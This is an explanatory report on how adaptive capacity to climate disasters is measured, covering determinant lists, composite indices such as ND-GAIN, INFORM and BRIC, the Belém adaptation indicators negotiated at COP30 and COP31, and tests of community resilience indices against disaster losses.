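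Like other household data, self-ratings may miss what people can do together. Matin and colleagues describe research in Mexico in which most respondents thought of development as a better life for themselves or their families. People who think this way may rate their own prospects rather than their town's.

An assessor with enough resources should collect both kinds of score, break them down by group, and look most closely at the groups whose two scores disagree. Suppose Millside's renters score badly on the city's index but say they are confident. They may help one another in ways that the index misses, or they may not know what the wall has done to the river. In the first case the city should change its index, and in the second it should warn the renters. The assessor could probably find out which case applies with a few days of interviews.

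## Choosing what to measure: the determinants of adaptive capacity

After deciding what should survive, and for whom, an assessor has to choose what to measure. Researchers call the conditions that raise or lower adaptive capacity its determinants. Most assessors start with a list of determinants and then look for an indicator of each, so any determinant missing from the list will probably be missing from the score too.

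### The IPCC's six determinants

The IPCC's 2001 Working Group II report gives an early and influential list of determinants. Climate researchers had written very little about adaptive capacity by then, so the IPCC borrowed from work on natural hazards, resource management and development.

| Determinant | Why it should help | A case the IPCC cites |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | Adaptation costs money | In coastal Guyana, the most vulnerable households had low incomes and poor housing |
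| Technology | It widens the choice of responses | Asian farmers will need rice that tolerates heat |
| Information and skills | People must see the need to adapt, know their options and be able to carry one out | In north-east Brazil, illiteracy and poverty go with low adaptive capacity |
| Infrastructure | People rely on power, drains and buildings | On the Philippine island of Mindanao, drought halted the hydroelectric production behind over 90% of the electricity |
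| Institutions | They help people act together and decide who may use what | In Latin America, unstable farm policies made food production more vulnerable |
| Equity | Resources only help people who have access to them | In Tokyo, homeless people live in hazardous places and have few means of protecting themselves |

The Mindanao case doesn't fit the list well, because the island's modern infrastructure was its weak point. The IPCC also cites research in which fixed buildings and drains made a neighbourhood less able to respond. An assessor who only counted power stations and drains would have scored both places too high.

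The six determinants also overlap, as the IPCC acknowledges. Rich countries tend to have better schools, roads and courts, so an index with an indicator for each may count wealth several times. In its next assessment the IPCC (2007) reported that high income per person was neither a necessary nor a sufficient indicator of the capacity to adapt.

### Five domains that include the will to change

Cinner and colleagues (2018), in *Building adaptive capacity to climate change in tropical coastal communities*, argue that investment in adaptation has relied on a very narrow idea of adaptive capacity. They propose five domains, which in the flood town might look like this:

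- **Assets:** savings, boats and insurance.
- **Flexibility:** whether a shopkeeper on the riverfront could move or earn a living some other way.
- **Organization:** whether residents can agree on a building rule and enforce it.
- **Learning:** whether anyone works out that a new car park upstream made the last flood worse, and changes the plan.
- **Agency:** whether residents are in a position to decide for themselves to change or stay as they are.

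Half of the IPCC's list (economic resources, technology and infrastructure) fits mostly under assets. Institutions correspond roughly to organization, and information and skills to learning. Equity no longer has its own heading, which is a loss because averages easily hide people like Millside's renters. But Cinner and colleagues add agency and flexibility, and measuring flexibility could help an assessor detect a rigidity trap.

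### Whether one weakness can spoil the rest

Suppose the flood town scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for technology and 0.1 for institutions. The mean is 0.63, but if the council can't pass any rule that landowners dislike, the money and technology may achieve nothing. The minimum, 0.1, would then be a better measure of the town's adaptive capacity.

Yohe and Tol (2001), in *Indicators for Social and Economic Coping Capacity*, proposed that the weakest determinant limits adaptive capacity, an idea known as the weakest-link hypothesis. Their eight determinants include two that are not headings in the IPCC's list: ways of spreading risk, such as insurance, and public understanding of where a threat comes from.

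They scored individual adaptations from 0 to 5 on seven of the determinants (the eighth is the range of adaptations available). They took the lowest of the seven scores as each adaptation's feasibility and multiplied it by a number from 0 to 1 for how well the adaptation would work. The highest result among all the adaptations became the score for the whole system, so a country can have many poor options and still score well if it has one good one.

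Yohe and Tol tried this on flooding along the Rhine in the Netherlands, using expert judgement to score six options. Storing excess water in Germany scored poorly because it would need so much international cooperation. Deepening and widening the river bed was the most feasible option but could not eliminate the risk. Higher dikes scored highest, at 3.0 out of 5, followed by the river bed at 2.4. The third-best option scored only 1, so the Dutch had one decent alternative if the judgement about dikes was wrong. Yohe and Tol say they had not expected this result, which is mildly reassuring because the method relies so much on opinion.

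In *The Weakest Link Hypothesis for Adaptive Capacity* (2006), Tol and Yohe tested the idea on national data. They used a formula in which a single number, γ (gamma), controls how far strength in one determinant can make up for weakness in another:

*S* = (*w*₁*A*₁^(1−γ) + *w*₂*A*₂^(1−γ) + …)^(1/(1−γ))

Here *S* is the inverse of vulnerability, each *A* is a determinant's score and each *w* is its weight. The table shows the formula's results, with equal weights, for the flood town and for a second town that scores 0.6 on every determinant.

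| γ | How the scores combine | Flood town (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Second town (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | Weakness costs more | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | Weakness costs more still | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Infinity | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Tol and Yohe estimated γ for six outcomes. It was 0.90 for the share of people affected by natural disasters (68 countries) and 0.60 for infant mortality (49 countries). They also saw some support for the hypothesis in drinking water data, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out an ordinary mean. For life expectancy, nutrition and sanitation, an ordinary mean fitted about as well as any alternative.

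The strict version of the hypothesis failed, but there is some support for a milder version, in which a serious weakness harms a country more than an average implies but other strengths can partly compensate. The flood town still ranks behind the second town under the milder version, so an assessor should at least report the lowest score next to the mean. The evidence is indirect, though, because infant mortality and access to sanitation describe how well people live now rather than how well they would adapt to something new.

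In the same test, 24 of the 34 potential determinants that Tol and Yohe started with had no significant effect, and those that did differed from one outcome to the next. They concluded that "there is no such thing as a general adaptive capacity". If they are right, a list of determinants that works for floods may be a poor guide to a civilization's readiness for transformative AI.

### Choosing indicators by their correlation with deaths

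An assessor can keep only the indicators that track real harm, rather than relying on theory alone. *The determinants of vulnerability and adaptive capacity at the national level* (Brooks, Adger and Kelly, 2005) derives a set of national indicators from data aggregated by decade. *New indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity* (Adger, Brooks and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report from the same project, describes the procedure in detail.

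The researchers collected candidate indicators of nine kinds, from economic well-being to forests and water, and compared 44 of them with deaths from climate-related disasters. They took the death totals from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and mainly used those for the 1980s and 1990s because earlier records were unreliable. They shuffled the data repeatedly to see how often chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the real one, and kept an indicator if that happened less than 10% of the time.

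Eleven survived:

- four measures of health and living conditions (access to sanitation, calorie intake, maternal mortality and life expectancy);
- three measures of literacy (among adults, among young people, and among women relative to men);
- four measures of governance (voice and accountability, civil liberties, political rights and government effectiveness).

Income per person narrowly missed the cutoff, at 12%. Adger and colleagues concluded that a country's adaptive capacity depends more on social infrastructure and accountable institutions than on the size of its economy. Yet Yohe and Tol, using the same database, had found that income strongly predicted the share of people affected by disasters, which fell by about 1% for each 1% rise in income. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of outcome. Yohe and Tol's result covered people whom disasters affected but did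 not kill, and income was only a borderline predictor of deaths. An assessor might therefore leave income off the list if the goal is to prevent deaths, but put it at the top if the goal is to keep people from losing their homes.

The evidence for the eleven indicators that passed is weaker than it looks. With 44 candidates and a 10% cut-off, about four should pass by chance. Access to sanitation, the strongest of the eleven, had a correlation of −0.39 with deaths, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. The analysis did not control for how many storms and droughts each country faced. The researchers also chose the indicators for their fit with these deaths, so the same deaths cannot independently test the index.

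Adger and colleagues combined the eleven into a score from 10 to 50, with higher scores for more vulnerable countries. Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia all scored 50, and 20 of the 22 highest-scoring countries were in sub-Saharan Africa. Small island states did not stand out, although a single hurricane can hit most of an island's population. The researchers thought the index underestimated the islands' vulnerability because it did not include geography. They recommended using such scores only to sort countries into broad groups.

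Deaths in a disaster also depend heavily on clean water and working clinics in the week after it strikes, so an index built this way may measure coping capacity more than adaptive capacity.

### Why people with the means to adapt often don't

All of these lists assume that people who are able to adapt will do so. Mortreux and Barnett (2017) reviewed the evidence on that assumption in *Adaptive Capacity: Exploring the Research Frontier*. They found little evidence, and it did not support the idea that high capacity leads to good adaptation.

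In northern Burkina Faso, the Fulbe traditionally had more wealth and standing than the Rimaaibe. But the Rimaaibe were adapting better because they earned their living in several ways, which Fulbe values, such as a preference for living apart in the bush, discouraged. Around a lagoon in South India, the most vulnerable households were fairly wealthy but depended entirely on fishing. In both places, ranking households by assets would have put them in the wrong order.

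Rich countries have a gap between capacity and action too. In one survey of more than 300 examples of adaptation in the United Kingdom, over half were research activities. Barnett and another colleague argued that Australian governments favour research partly because it lets them put off hard decisions. Research is a plausible indicator of learning, so a country could score well on an index by studying a problem while delaying action on it.

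Mortreux and Barnett looked for explanations in studies of fires, floods and heatwaves, and identified six factors that affect whether households use the capacity they have:

- attitudes to risk;
- personal experience;
- trust in authorities and expectations of them;
- attachment to a place;
- competing concerns;
- the make-up of the household and how its members decide.

Risk perception can fail even when people know the facts. Elderly people in a British study agreed that heatwaves endanger the old but did not think of themselves as old, and few took precautions. The effects of experience are less predictable. A frightening fire leads some people to prepare and others to conclude that nothing would help, and a near miss can leave people overconfident.

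Trust in authorities can also either help or hinder adaptation. People who distrust officials may ignore their advice, while people who trust them may wait to be told what to do. During the Black Saturday fires in the Australian state of Victoria, some of those who died had been waiting for a direct warning before leaving. Many lived in fairly wealthy communities that would have scored well on standard measures.

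The best evidence on motivation comes from a study of rice farmers in Sri Lanka, which compared two ways of predicting whether they intended to adapt to drought. One used assets and demographics, and the other used beliefs about risk, village identity and whether adaptation would work. Beliefs predicted intentions better, and the strongest predictor was farmers' confidence that they could act effectively. This supports Cinner and colleagues' decision to include agency, though farmers who intend to adapt may not manage to do so. Some frameworks for rating institutions now also score motivation.

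### Starting from past behaviour

Engle's 2011 proposal to study how places came through recent droughts and floods avoids part of this problem because it begins with what people did. In the flood town, an assessor following a theory-driven list would count savings and read the flood plan, while one following Engle would ask what the council changed after the last two floods, who objected, and how it got the money. In the Burkina Faso research, looking at behaviour revealed an advantage that a list of assets would have missed.

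An assessor can combine the two approaches by using studies of past stress to identify which determinants mattered, then looking for those determinants in places that have no such record. But if the determinants differ from one risk to another, as Tol and Yohe found, a list drawn from past floods is most reliable when the next threat is also a flood.

### How little the lists agree

Nearly every list includes money or other assets, and most include education and some form of institutions, but the lists differ on what else to include. Natural resources are a separate category in the "five capitals" (natural, physical, financial, social and human) that many assessments borrow from research on rural livelihoods, and in the categories that Adger and colleagues used, but not among the IPCC's six headings. Yohe and Tol treat insurance as a separate determinant, and Cinner and colleagues do the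 same with agency. Two competent assessors following different published lists could therefore measure mostly different things in the same town.

Mortreux and Barnett's six factors also describe households, so studying motivation does not necessarily fix the field's reliance on household data. Elrick-Barr, Plummer and Smith (2022), in *Third-generation adaptive capacity assessment for climate-resilient development*, object that researchers have studied what individuals have and what motivates them to use it, but have neglected how capacity passes between individuals and groups. A retired engineer who joins the flood town's council may add more to the town's capacity than a grant would, even though no household's assets change.

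Mortreux and Barnett think the theory behind asset-based lists makes most sense for households, may have some relevance to small villages, and has very little relevance to countries. Governments and international agencies still wanted national scores, partly because climate negotiators needed a way to compare countries, and researchers have kept producing these scores.

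## Scoring countries: ND-GAIN, INFORM and the Belém indicators

Two of the best-known national scores are the ND-GAIN Country Index and the INFORM Risk Index. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame produce ND-GAIN, which combines a country's vulnerability to climate change with its readiness to adapt. The European Commission's research centre produces INFORM with UN agencies and other humanitarian organizations. It rates the risk of crises that could overwhelm a country's ability to respond. Governments have also negotiated the 59 Belém Adaptation Indicators, which aren't combined into a single score.

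### From raw data to a score

An index needs figures for nearly every country, so it mostly uses data that statistics offices and international agencies already publish. Literacy rates and phone subscriptions are easy to find, but hardly anyone publishes how often a ministry changes its flood plan after the plan fails. The available data therefore cover countries' resources better than their learning.

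The next step is to put the indicators on a common scale. Suppose 60% of people in a country have safe drinking water, and coverage elsewhere ranges from 40% to 100%. Rescaling between the lowest and highest values gives the country a score of 0.33. If the worst-served country then improves from 40% to 55%, the first country's score falls to 0.11, although nothing there has changed. With the ends of the scale fixed in advance at 0% and 100%, the score is 0.60 both times. ND-GAIN uses fixed reference points for this reason.

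Very uneven data need another adjustment. If 1,000 people live on flood plains in one country, 10,000 in another and a million in a third, simple rescaling from 0 to 1 gives the second country 0.01, almost the same as the first. Taking logarithms before rescaling gives it 0.33. INFORM does this for some measures of exposure, because a few very large countries would otherwise make the rest look alike.

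Missing data can raise a country's score. A country that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 on three measures of capacity averages 0.57, but without the third figure it averages 0.75. ND-GAIN fills gaps between known years by linear interpolation and otherwise uses the nearest available year. This works for literacy, which changes slowly, but works badly for a country where a war has just closed the schools. INFORM publishes a separate reliability rating for each country's data, which accounts for missing figures, old figures and conflict.

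Even equal weights are a choice, because the way indicators are grouped affects how much each one counts. In the version of ND-GAIN published in 2015, readiness was the plain average of an economic, a governance and a social component. The economic component had one indicator and the other two had four each, so the economic indicator made up a third of readiness and each of the others a twelfth. This grouping made ease of doing business count four times as much as the rule of law, without anyone having to argue that it should.

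### How ND-GAIN combines vulnerability and readiness

ND-GAIN's vulnerability score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst, and covers food, water, health, ecosystems, human settlements and infrastructure. In the 2015 version each of these sectors had six indicators, two each for exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity. Readiness also runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and is meant to show whether a country could put investment in adaptation to good use. The final score is

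ND-GAIN = (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

Adding 1 and multiplying by 50 only rescales the result to between 0 and 100. A country with a readiness of 0.40 and a vulnerability of 0.55 scores 42.5.

| Country (invented) | Readiness | Vulnerability | ND-GAIN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 42.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 42.5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 42.5 |

These countries need different things. Country C is in great danger but could probably spend money well, while B is safer but has weak institutions that might waste it. ND-GAIN's stated purpose is to help governments, businesses and communities decide where to invest, and for that the two components are much more useful than the total. ND-GAIN publishes both components and plots countries on a chart with one on each axis.

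The indicators that ND-GAIN labels "adaptive capacity" have a small effect on a country's final score. They make up a third of vulnerability, so moving from the worst possible value to the best on all of them would raise the score by about 17 points out of 100. ND-GAIN counts some of what this report means by adaptive capacity, such as education and the quality of government, under readiness instead. To measure how well a country can learn and reorganize, a reader would have to separate the index into its indicators and recombine some of them.

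### Why INFORM multiplies

INFORM has three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. They are hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. Its makers take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the three and taking the cube root:

INFORM = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

| Hazard and exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Ordinary mean | INFORM |
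|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

The country in the middle row might have frequent earthquakes but also sound buildings and good hospitals. An ordinary mean would rate it as risky as the country with three 4s. Multiplying the scores gives it a lower risk, which makes sense because a humanitarian crisis needs both a hazard and people it can badly harm.

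The geometric mean has nearly the opposite effect here from its effect in tests of the weakest-link hypothesis, where one bad score lowered a country's capacity. Because INFORM's scores rise with danger, one good score lowers a country's overall risk. The country in the last row has very poor coping capacity but few known hazards, so its risk comes out level with that of the first. This is reasonable for a relief agency deciding where to store tents this year, but it would mislead someone worried about unprecedented shocks, because the hazard score covers only hazards that somebody has thought to count.

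INFORM is meant to guide priorities in prevention, preparedness and response. It rates the conditions that make a crisis likely but does not forecast particular crises. The index is mostly about coping rather than adapting, as the name of its third dimension, "lack of coping capacity", suggests.

### What the scores have predicted

The most favourable evidence for these indices comes from death rates. The IPCC's 2022 report on impacts and adaptation sorted countries by vulnerability, using INFORM and a similar index, the WorldRiskIndex. Between 2010 and 2020, floods, droughts and storms killed people at 15 times the rate in highly vulnerable regions as in regions with very low vulnerability. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, which is a reason to take the broad groupings seriously.

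The comparison is weaker support for individual scores, because it contrasts the two ends of the scale and reveals little about whether a country ranked 60th is better placed than one ranked 80th. Poor countries crowd one end and rich countries the other, so sorting countries by income might have separated them about as well. The comparison is also partly circular, because INFORM's measure of vulnerability includes people affected by recent disasters.

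Richer countries also score higher on ND-GAIN, and the link is so close that its makers publish a second version adjusted for income. They fit a line that predicts each country's score from its gross domestic product per person, then report how far above or below the line the country lies. A poor country well above the line may be doing something that richer neighbours could learn from. The adjusted version is probably more interesting for studying adaptive capacity, although it also removes any real advantage that money brings.

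Predicting deaths also differs from predicting adaptation, and Mortreux and Barnett found little evidence linking measured capacity to later adaptation. A fairer test would take scores from a past year, pair countries that had similar incomes and later faced similar storms, and check whether the higher-scoring country in each pair lost less and changed more. Adger and colleagues advised relying only on the broad groups in their own index, and the same advice applies to ND-GAIN and INFORM until each passes such a test.

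### A global goal without a number

Researchers can rank countries without consulting them, but governments wanted a measure that they had agreed on themselves, because Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement set a global goal on adaptation without any figures. UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation*, a decision from the 2024 talks under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), restates that goal as "enhancing adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability". Unlike the treaty's warming goal, which is set in degrees, the adaptation goal rested on three concepts that researchers have struggled to measure.

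Governments took eight years to make the goal more specific. At COP28, the 2023 round of the annual UN climate talks, they adopted a framework with 11 targets. As Hong (2026) explains in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re: global goal on adaptation*, seven cover themes such as water, food and health, and four cover the stages of a repeating cycle: assessing risks, planning, acting, and monitoring and learning. Governments specified that the framework was not a basis for comparing countries, whereas ND-GAIN and INFORM are designed for that purpose.

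The targets still needed indicators. A group of 78 technical experts spent about a year cutting more than 9,000 candidates to 490 and then to 100. UNFCCC's *Workshop under the United Arab Emirates–Belém work programme* (2025) records that they presented their final list at a workshop in October 2025, a month before governments met in Belém, Brazil, for COP30.

### What happened to the experts' list in Belém

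The African and Arab groups of countries wanted two more years of work before anyone adopted the list. Many of their members lacked the data and staff to report on 100 indicators. The two groups also objected to indicators of domestic spending, which could shift attention away from what rich countries had promised to pay and toward what poor countries were already paying. According to Down To Earth's *COP30*, Japan, by contrast, warned that reopening the list would risk delay, and Uruguay, speaking for a group of Latin American countries, urged governments to adopt a decision in Belém.

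Negotiators did adopt a decision, but its list had 59 indicators, down from the experts' 100, as OGN News reported. They had also rewritten indicators, so the 59 were not simply a subset of the experts' list. Uruguay had asked for a decision when the talks opened, but it objected to this one. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) describes how Uruguay, Panama and several others denounced the chair for gavelling the decision through while their delegations were signalling points of order. They complained that the final text erased two years of technical work.

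Rewording can ruin an indicator. Suppose "percentage of households with safe drinking water throughout the last drought" became "progress in strengthening the climate resilience of water supply." The original is awkward to measure, but two competent people could measure it and get similar answers. The new version might please every delegation because each can decide what counts as progress, but this also means that no country can score badly and nobody can learn anything from the scores.

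The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, thought the adopted list contained key elements for judging global progress, including indicators of finance, technology and training. But IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* calls the list as a whole incoherent, and notes that the technical work had become tightly tied to high-level bargaining over money. *Next Steps for the Belém Adaptation Indicators Discussion Paper*, from another think tank, the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), lists remaining concerns about credibility, usability and scientific robustness.

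The African and Arab groups got their two years, but after the adoption rather than before it. The decision set up a process called the Belém–Addis vision, named after the host cities of COP30 (Belém) and COP32 (Addis Ababa). According to Hong, countries may test the indicators at their own discretion and use them in their national reports and plans, while a technical task force helps improve the methods and the "metadata".

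An indicator's metadata specify its definition, unit, source and method of calculation. Suppose an indicator is the share of people covered by an early warning system. In one country, 90% of people live within range of a phone mast, but only half received the last flood warning. Without metadata, the country could report either 90% or 50%. Its neighbour may use the other definition, and then nobody can add the two figures together.

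### The trial and the decision at COP31

The trial began slowly. In June 2026, governments meeting in Bonn could not agree on a text about the adaptation goal. One observer quoted in Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) called progress "stuck, stalled or deferred". That month, C2ES's *Considerations for the Belem Addis Vision on Adaptation* (2026) warned that the new process had a broad, unclear mandate and no defined structure, and that it overlapped with much other work.

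The UN reviews collective progress on climate change only every five years, in a "global stocktake". The second stocktake started in November 2026 and is due to finish in 2028. If governments had failed to launch the task force at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, a full count of how the world is adapting could have been delayed until 2033, according to Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31* (2026).

They did launch it at the Antalya talks, which ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without the broad political deal that the hosts had proposed. Governments still adopted a decision on the global goal on adaptation, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' positions, and consider the adopted decisions weak. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches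 agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that delegates approved further work on the indicators, with a task force that will use countries' voluntary tests to improve them.

A draft from 19 November, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), gives a good idea of how negotiators expected this to work:

- Countries would report on their tests by 31 August 2027, including problems and missing data.
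- UN staff would summarize the reports by the end of September.
- The task force would write a factsheet and guidance for each of the 59 indicators, and would stop work in November 2027.
- Its output would be "technical, voluntary and non-prescriptive".

Under the same draft, the task force would sort the indicators by how mature their methods were and, for some, set out the steps needed to develop a method. Some of the indicators that governments had adopted a year earlier may therefore still lack a method of calculation.

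Negotiators had also not settled who should sit on the task force. In two of the draft's three options, regional groups of governments, the least developed countries and small island states would nominate all 26 experts. In the third, they would nominate 19, and UN organizations and others outside government would recommend up to 11 more. The experts would serve independently under every option, but the options differ in how much say governments would have over who designs the measures that apply to them.

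COP32 opens on 8 November 2027, so countries have less than a year to test the indicators, and the results will arrive midway through the stocktake that is supposed to use them. The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research organization, had advised governments to start by piloting a small subset, with help from technical partners and climate funds, to find out which indicators are feasible and where data are missing (IIED, 2026). That seems right, because ten indicators that thirty countries have calculated in the same way would probably be more useful to the stocktake than 59 that each country has interpreted for itself. Kimura (2026), in *Promoting Effective Usage of the Belém Adaptation Indicators*, hopes for a system that supports both a credible global assessment and learning within countries, while leaving countries in charge of their own adaptation. Those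 aims conflict to some extent, since a global assessment needs every country to measure the same thing.

Governments plan to review the indicators in 2029, 14 years after the Paris Agreement, as part of a review of the whole framework.

### When money and blame depend on a number

Finance has caused the most disagreement throughout. At COP30 governments also agreed to aim to triple adaptation finance for developing countries by 2035, but did not specify the amount to be tripled. Developing countries start from the $40 billion a year that rich countries had promised to reach by 2025, which makes the target $120 billion a year. A donor could support the same target but start from what it believed countries had actually paid. If that were $25 billion a year, the target would be $75 billion.

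Countries also disagree about how to count adaptation finance. A $100 million loan on easy terms might be worth only $30 million as a grant, and a project that two agencies fund together can appear in both sets of accounts. At COP31 the African Group asked for common rules on the starting point, private money, the grant value of loans and double counting. Hong reports that developed countries proposed leaving adaptation finance out of the decision on the global goal. The EU, the UK and Norway said the subject belonged only in the separate finance talks, according to *Week One Recap* by Power Shift Africa, an African advocacy group. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference ended without a decision on the $120 billion target.

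The negotiators were behaving sensibly given their incentives. A government has a reason to look vulnerable if it expects aid to go to the countries that need it most, and a reason to look well prepared if it expects investors to prefer countries that are ready. If either could bring blame, a vague indicator is safest. Governments can do all this without lying, because they have plenty of choice in how they define terms, set baselines and handle gaps in the data.

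An index built from other indices inherits any distortions in them. The single economic indicator in ND-GAIN's 2015 version came from *Doing Business*, a World Bank ranking of how easy it was to run a company in each country. Governments competed to rise in the ranking, and some redesigned their regulations around its questions. The Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. Lawyers hired by the Bank reported that staff, under pressure from senior management, had altered figures, moving China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition.

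A score for how well a civilization can correct its course would be subject to the same pressures. The governments and companies being scored would also hold much of the data and have strong views on the definitions.

Researchers outside government, like those who produce ND-GAIN, can compare countries frankly, but they have to rely on data that others collected for other purposes, and governments can ignore the result. Governments can collect better data and act on them, but in Belém they accepted a measure only on terms that make it hard for any country to score badly. Keeping the records that officials use for learning separate from those they use to decide who pays would be a partial remedy. A water ministry is more likely to record that its drought plan failed if doing so cannot cost the country a grant.

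## Scoring communities and checking the scores against recovery

Researchers can test community scores much more thoroughly than country scores. The United States alone has more than 3,000 counties, the federal government collects the same figures for nearly all of them, and storms hit some of them each year. Several teams have used these data to test whether places with high scores fare better in disasters. Only some indices pass, and an index that passes on one outcome can fail on another.

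### How an American county gets its score

One of the best-known American indices is the Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities (BRIC), which the geographer Susan Cutter and two colleagues introduced in 2010. The current version has 49 variables in six categories (McCausland College of Arts and Sciences, *Baseline Resilience Indicators for Communities*).

| Category | Some of what it counts |
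|---|---|
| Social | Health insurance, access to doctors, food security, command of English |
| Economic | Home ownership, employment, income gaps by race and gender |
| Infrastructure | Sturdy housing, evacuation routes, medical capacity, fast internet |
| Institutional | Spending on mitigation, flood insurance, disaster training, a stable population |
| Community | Volunteering, civic organizations, religious affiliation, attachment to place |
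| Environmental | Natural flood buffers, local food supplies, ground that absorbs rain |

Most of the data come from open federal sources. BRIC rescales each variable to a range of 0 to 1, averages the variables within each category and adds the six averages. A county with averages of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 3.3 out of a possible 6.

Each variable's scale runs from the lowest county to the highest, so if every county doubled its spending on mitigation, no score would change. BRIC is therefore better at comparing counties in a given year than at showing whether they are all improving, though its developers also recommend it for tracking progress.

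BRIC also gives counties higher scores for a stable population and attachment to place. Both probably help people rebuild, but attachment to a place can also stop people from leaving a dangerous one. A county whose residents moved off the flood plain permanently might lose points for it.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose county A scores 3.4 on BRIC and county B scores 2.6, and a hurricane then does $40 million of damage in A and $10 million in B. A may have had more to lose, so the greater damage there doesn't necessarily mean the index failed. A researcher has to do four things before drawing a conclusion.

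1. **Choose the outcome.** Damage, deaths and lost jobs can each give a different answer. Choosing one in advance prevents the researcher from trying them all and reporting the one that worked.
2. **Control for the strength of the hazard and for exposure.** If A had $8 billion of buildings in the storm's path and B had $500 million, then A lost 0.5% of its buildings by value and B lost 2%. The comparison also has to allow for deeper water or stronger wind in one county.
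3. **Fix the time window.** The score should use only data from before the disaster, and the outcome needs a set end date. Employment may jump in the first year because of rebuilding work and fall once that work ends.
4. **Test on new events.** An index fitted to past disasters, as Adger and colleagues' was, needs other disasters to test it. A researcher can build the index on half of the events and test it on the rest.

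### Five indices tested on the same disasters

In 2017 Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues published the first comparison of several American indices against real disasters, *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*. Three of the five indices measure resilience, so a higher score should go with less harm:

- the original BRIC, with 36 variables in five categories;
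- the Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI), with 75 indicators for counties on or near the Gulf Coast;
- the Resilience Capacity Index (RCI), with 12 indicators for metropolitan areas, which also covers economic shocks such as factory closures.

The other two measure vulnerability, so a higher score should go with more harm. The University of South Carolina's Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) statistically condenses dozens of variables into about ten factors. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's index of the same name (SVI) adds up rankings on 15 census variables.

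The disasters were more than 67,000 county-level events in ten south-eastern states from 2000 to 2012, from hail to Hurricane Katrina. Together they caused over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths. For losses, the researchers fitted this equation separately for each index:

ln(loss) = *a* + *b* × index + *c* × ln(capital stock) + *d* × ln(event strength) + *e* × ln(number of disasters in the county)

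The capital stock is an estimate of the value of what the event could have damaged. An index passes if *b* has the expected sign and is statistically significant. For deaths, the researchers replaced the capital stock with population density and left out event strength, which many records lack. They also tested the indices against how often each county received a federal disaster declaration, which can release aid.

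The table gives the estimates of *b*, with their significance levels in brackets. The sizes of the estimates cannot be compared across rows because each index has its own scale.

| Index | Expected sign | Property losses | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIC | − | +0.31 (1%) | −0.15 (not significant) | +1.03 (1%) |
| CDRI | − | −0.37 (1%) | −1.01 (5%) | −0.05 (not significant) |
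| RCI | − | −0.16 (1%) | −0.64 (5%) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| SoVI | + | +0.06 (1%) | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.03 (1%) |
| SVI | + | +0.09 (1%) | +0.13 (10%) | −0.03 (10%) |

Four of the five indices passed the test for losses, and three passed the test for deaths. Only SoVI passed the test for declarations, although the paper's abstract reports two. No index passed all three tests, and BRIC passed none. Counties that BRIC rated more resilient suffered more damage from comparable events, and this result held in nearly every variation of the analysis.

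BRIC and CDRI scores correlated at 0.81 in the counties they share, yet the two indices gave opposite results on losses. Index makers often defend a new index by showing that it agrees with an established one, but this result suggests that such agreement is weak evidence for the new index.

The successes are modest. The equation implies that a county one standard deviation higher on CDRI would typically suffer about 15% less damage from a comparable event. That difference is useful, but the equation as a whole explained only 4% of the variation in losses among CDRI's counties, and no more than about 10% for any index.

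The test included only events that caused some damage or, for deaths, killed at least one person, so a county that came through a storm unharmed got no credit. The RCI's data came from 2009 and 2010, after many of the losses it was supposed to explain, so a disaster may itself have lowered a city's score. The CDRI's developers had already checked their index against losses and deaths on the Gulf Coast, which Bakkensen and colleagues think may partly explain why it did well.

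Disaster declarations are probably the weakest of the three outcome measures. They depend partly on politics, and a well-run county may be better at applying for aid. The current BRIC also counts experience with disaster aid as a strength, which would raise its scores for counties with many declarations.

Bakkensen and colleagues also point out that few of the researchers who built these indices had said which outcomes they expected the indices to predict. They recommend naming the outcome and testing parts of an index separately. Indicators meant to measure recovery, for example, could be compared with the number of days schools stay closed.

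### Different results after Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, used it to test SoVI, SVI and two alternatives on census tracts, which are much smaller than counties. They had four outcomes:

- the share of residents who applied for federal assistance;
- the share of homes with flood damage;
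- property losses relative to the local house price;
- the share of renters who lost belongings.

They controlled for water depth and for the tendency of neighbouring tracts to resemble one another. Of the 11 earlier validation studies they found, only about half had controlled for the hazard, and only one for similarity between neighbours.

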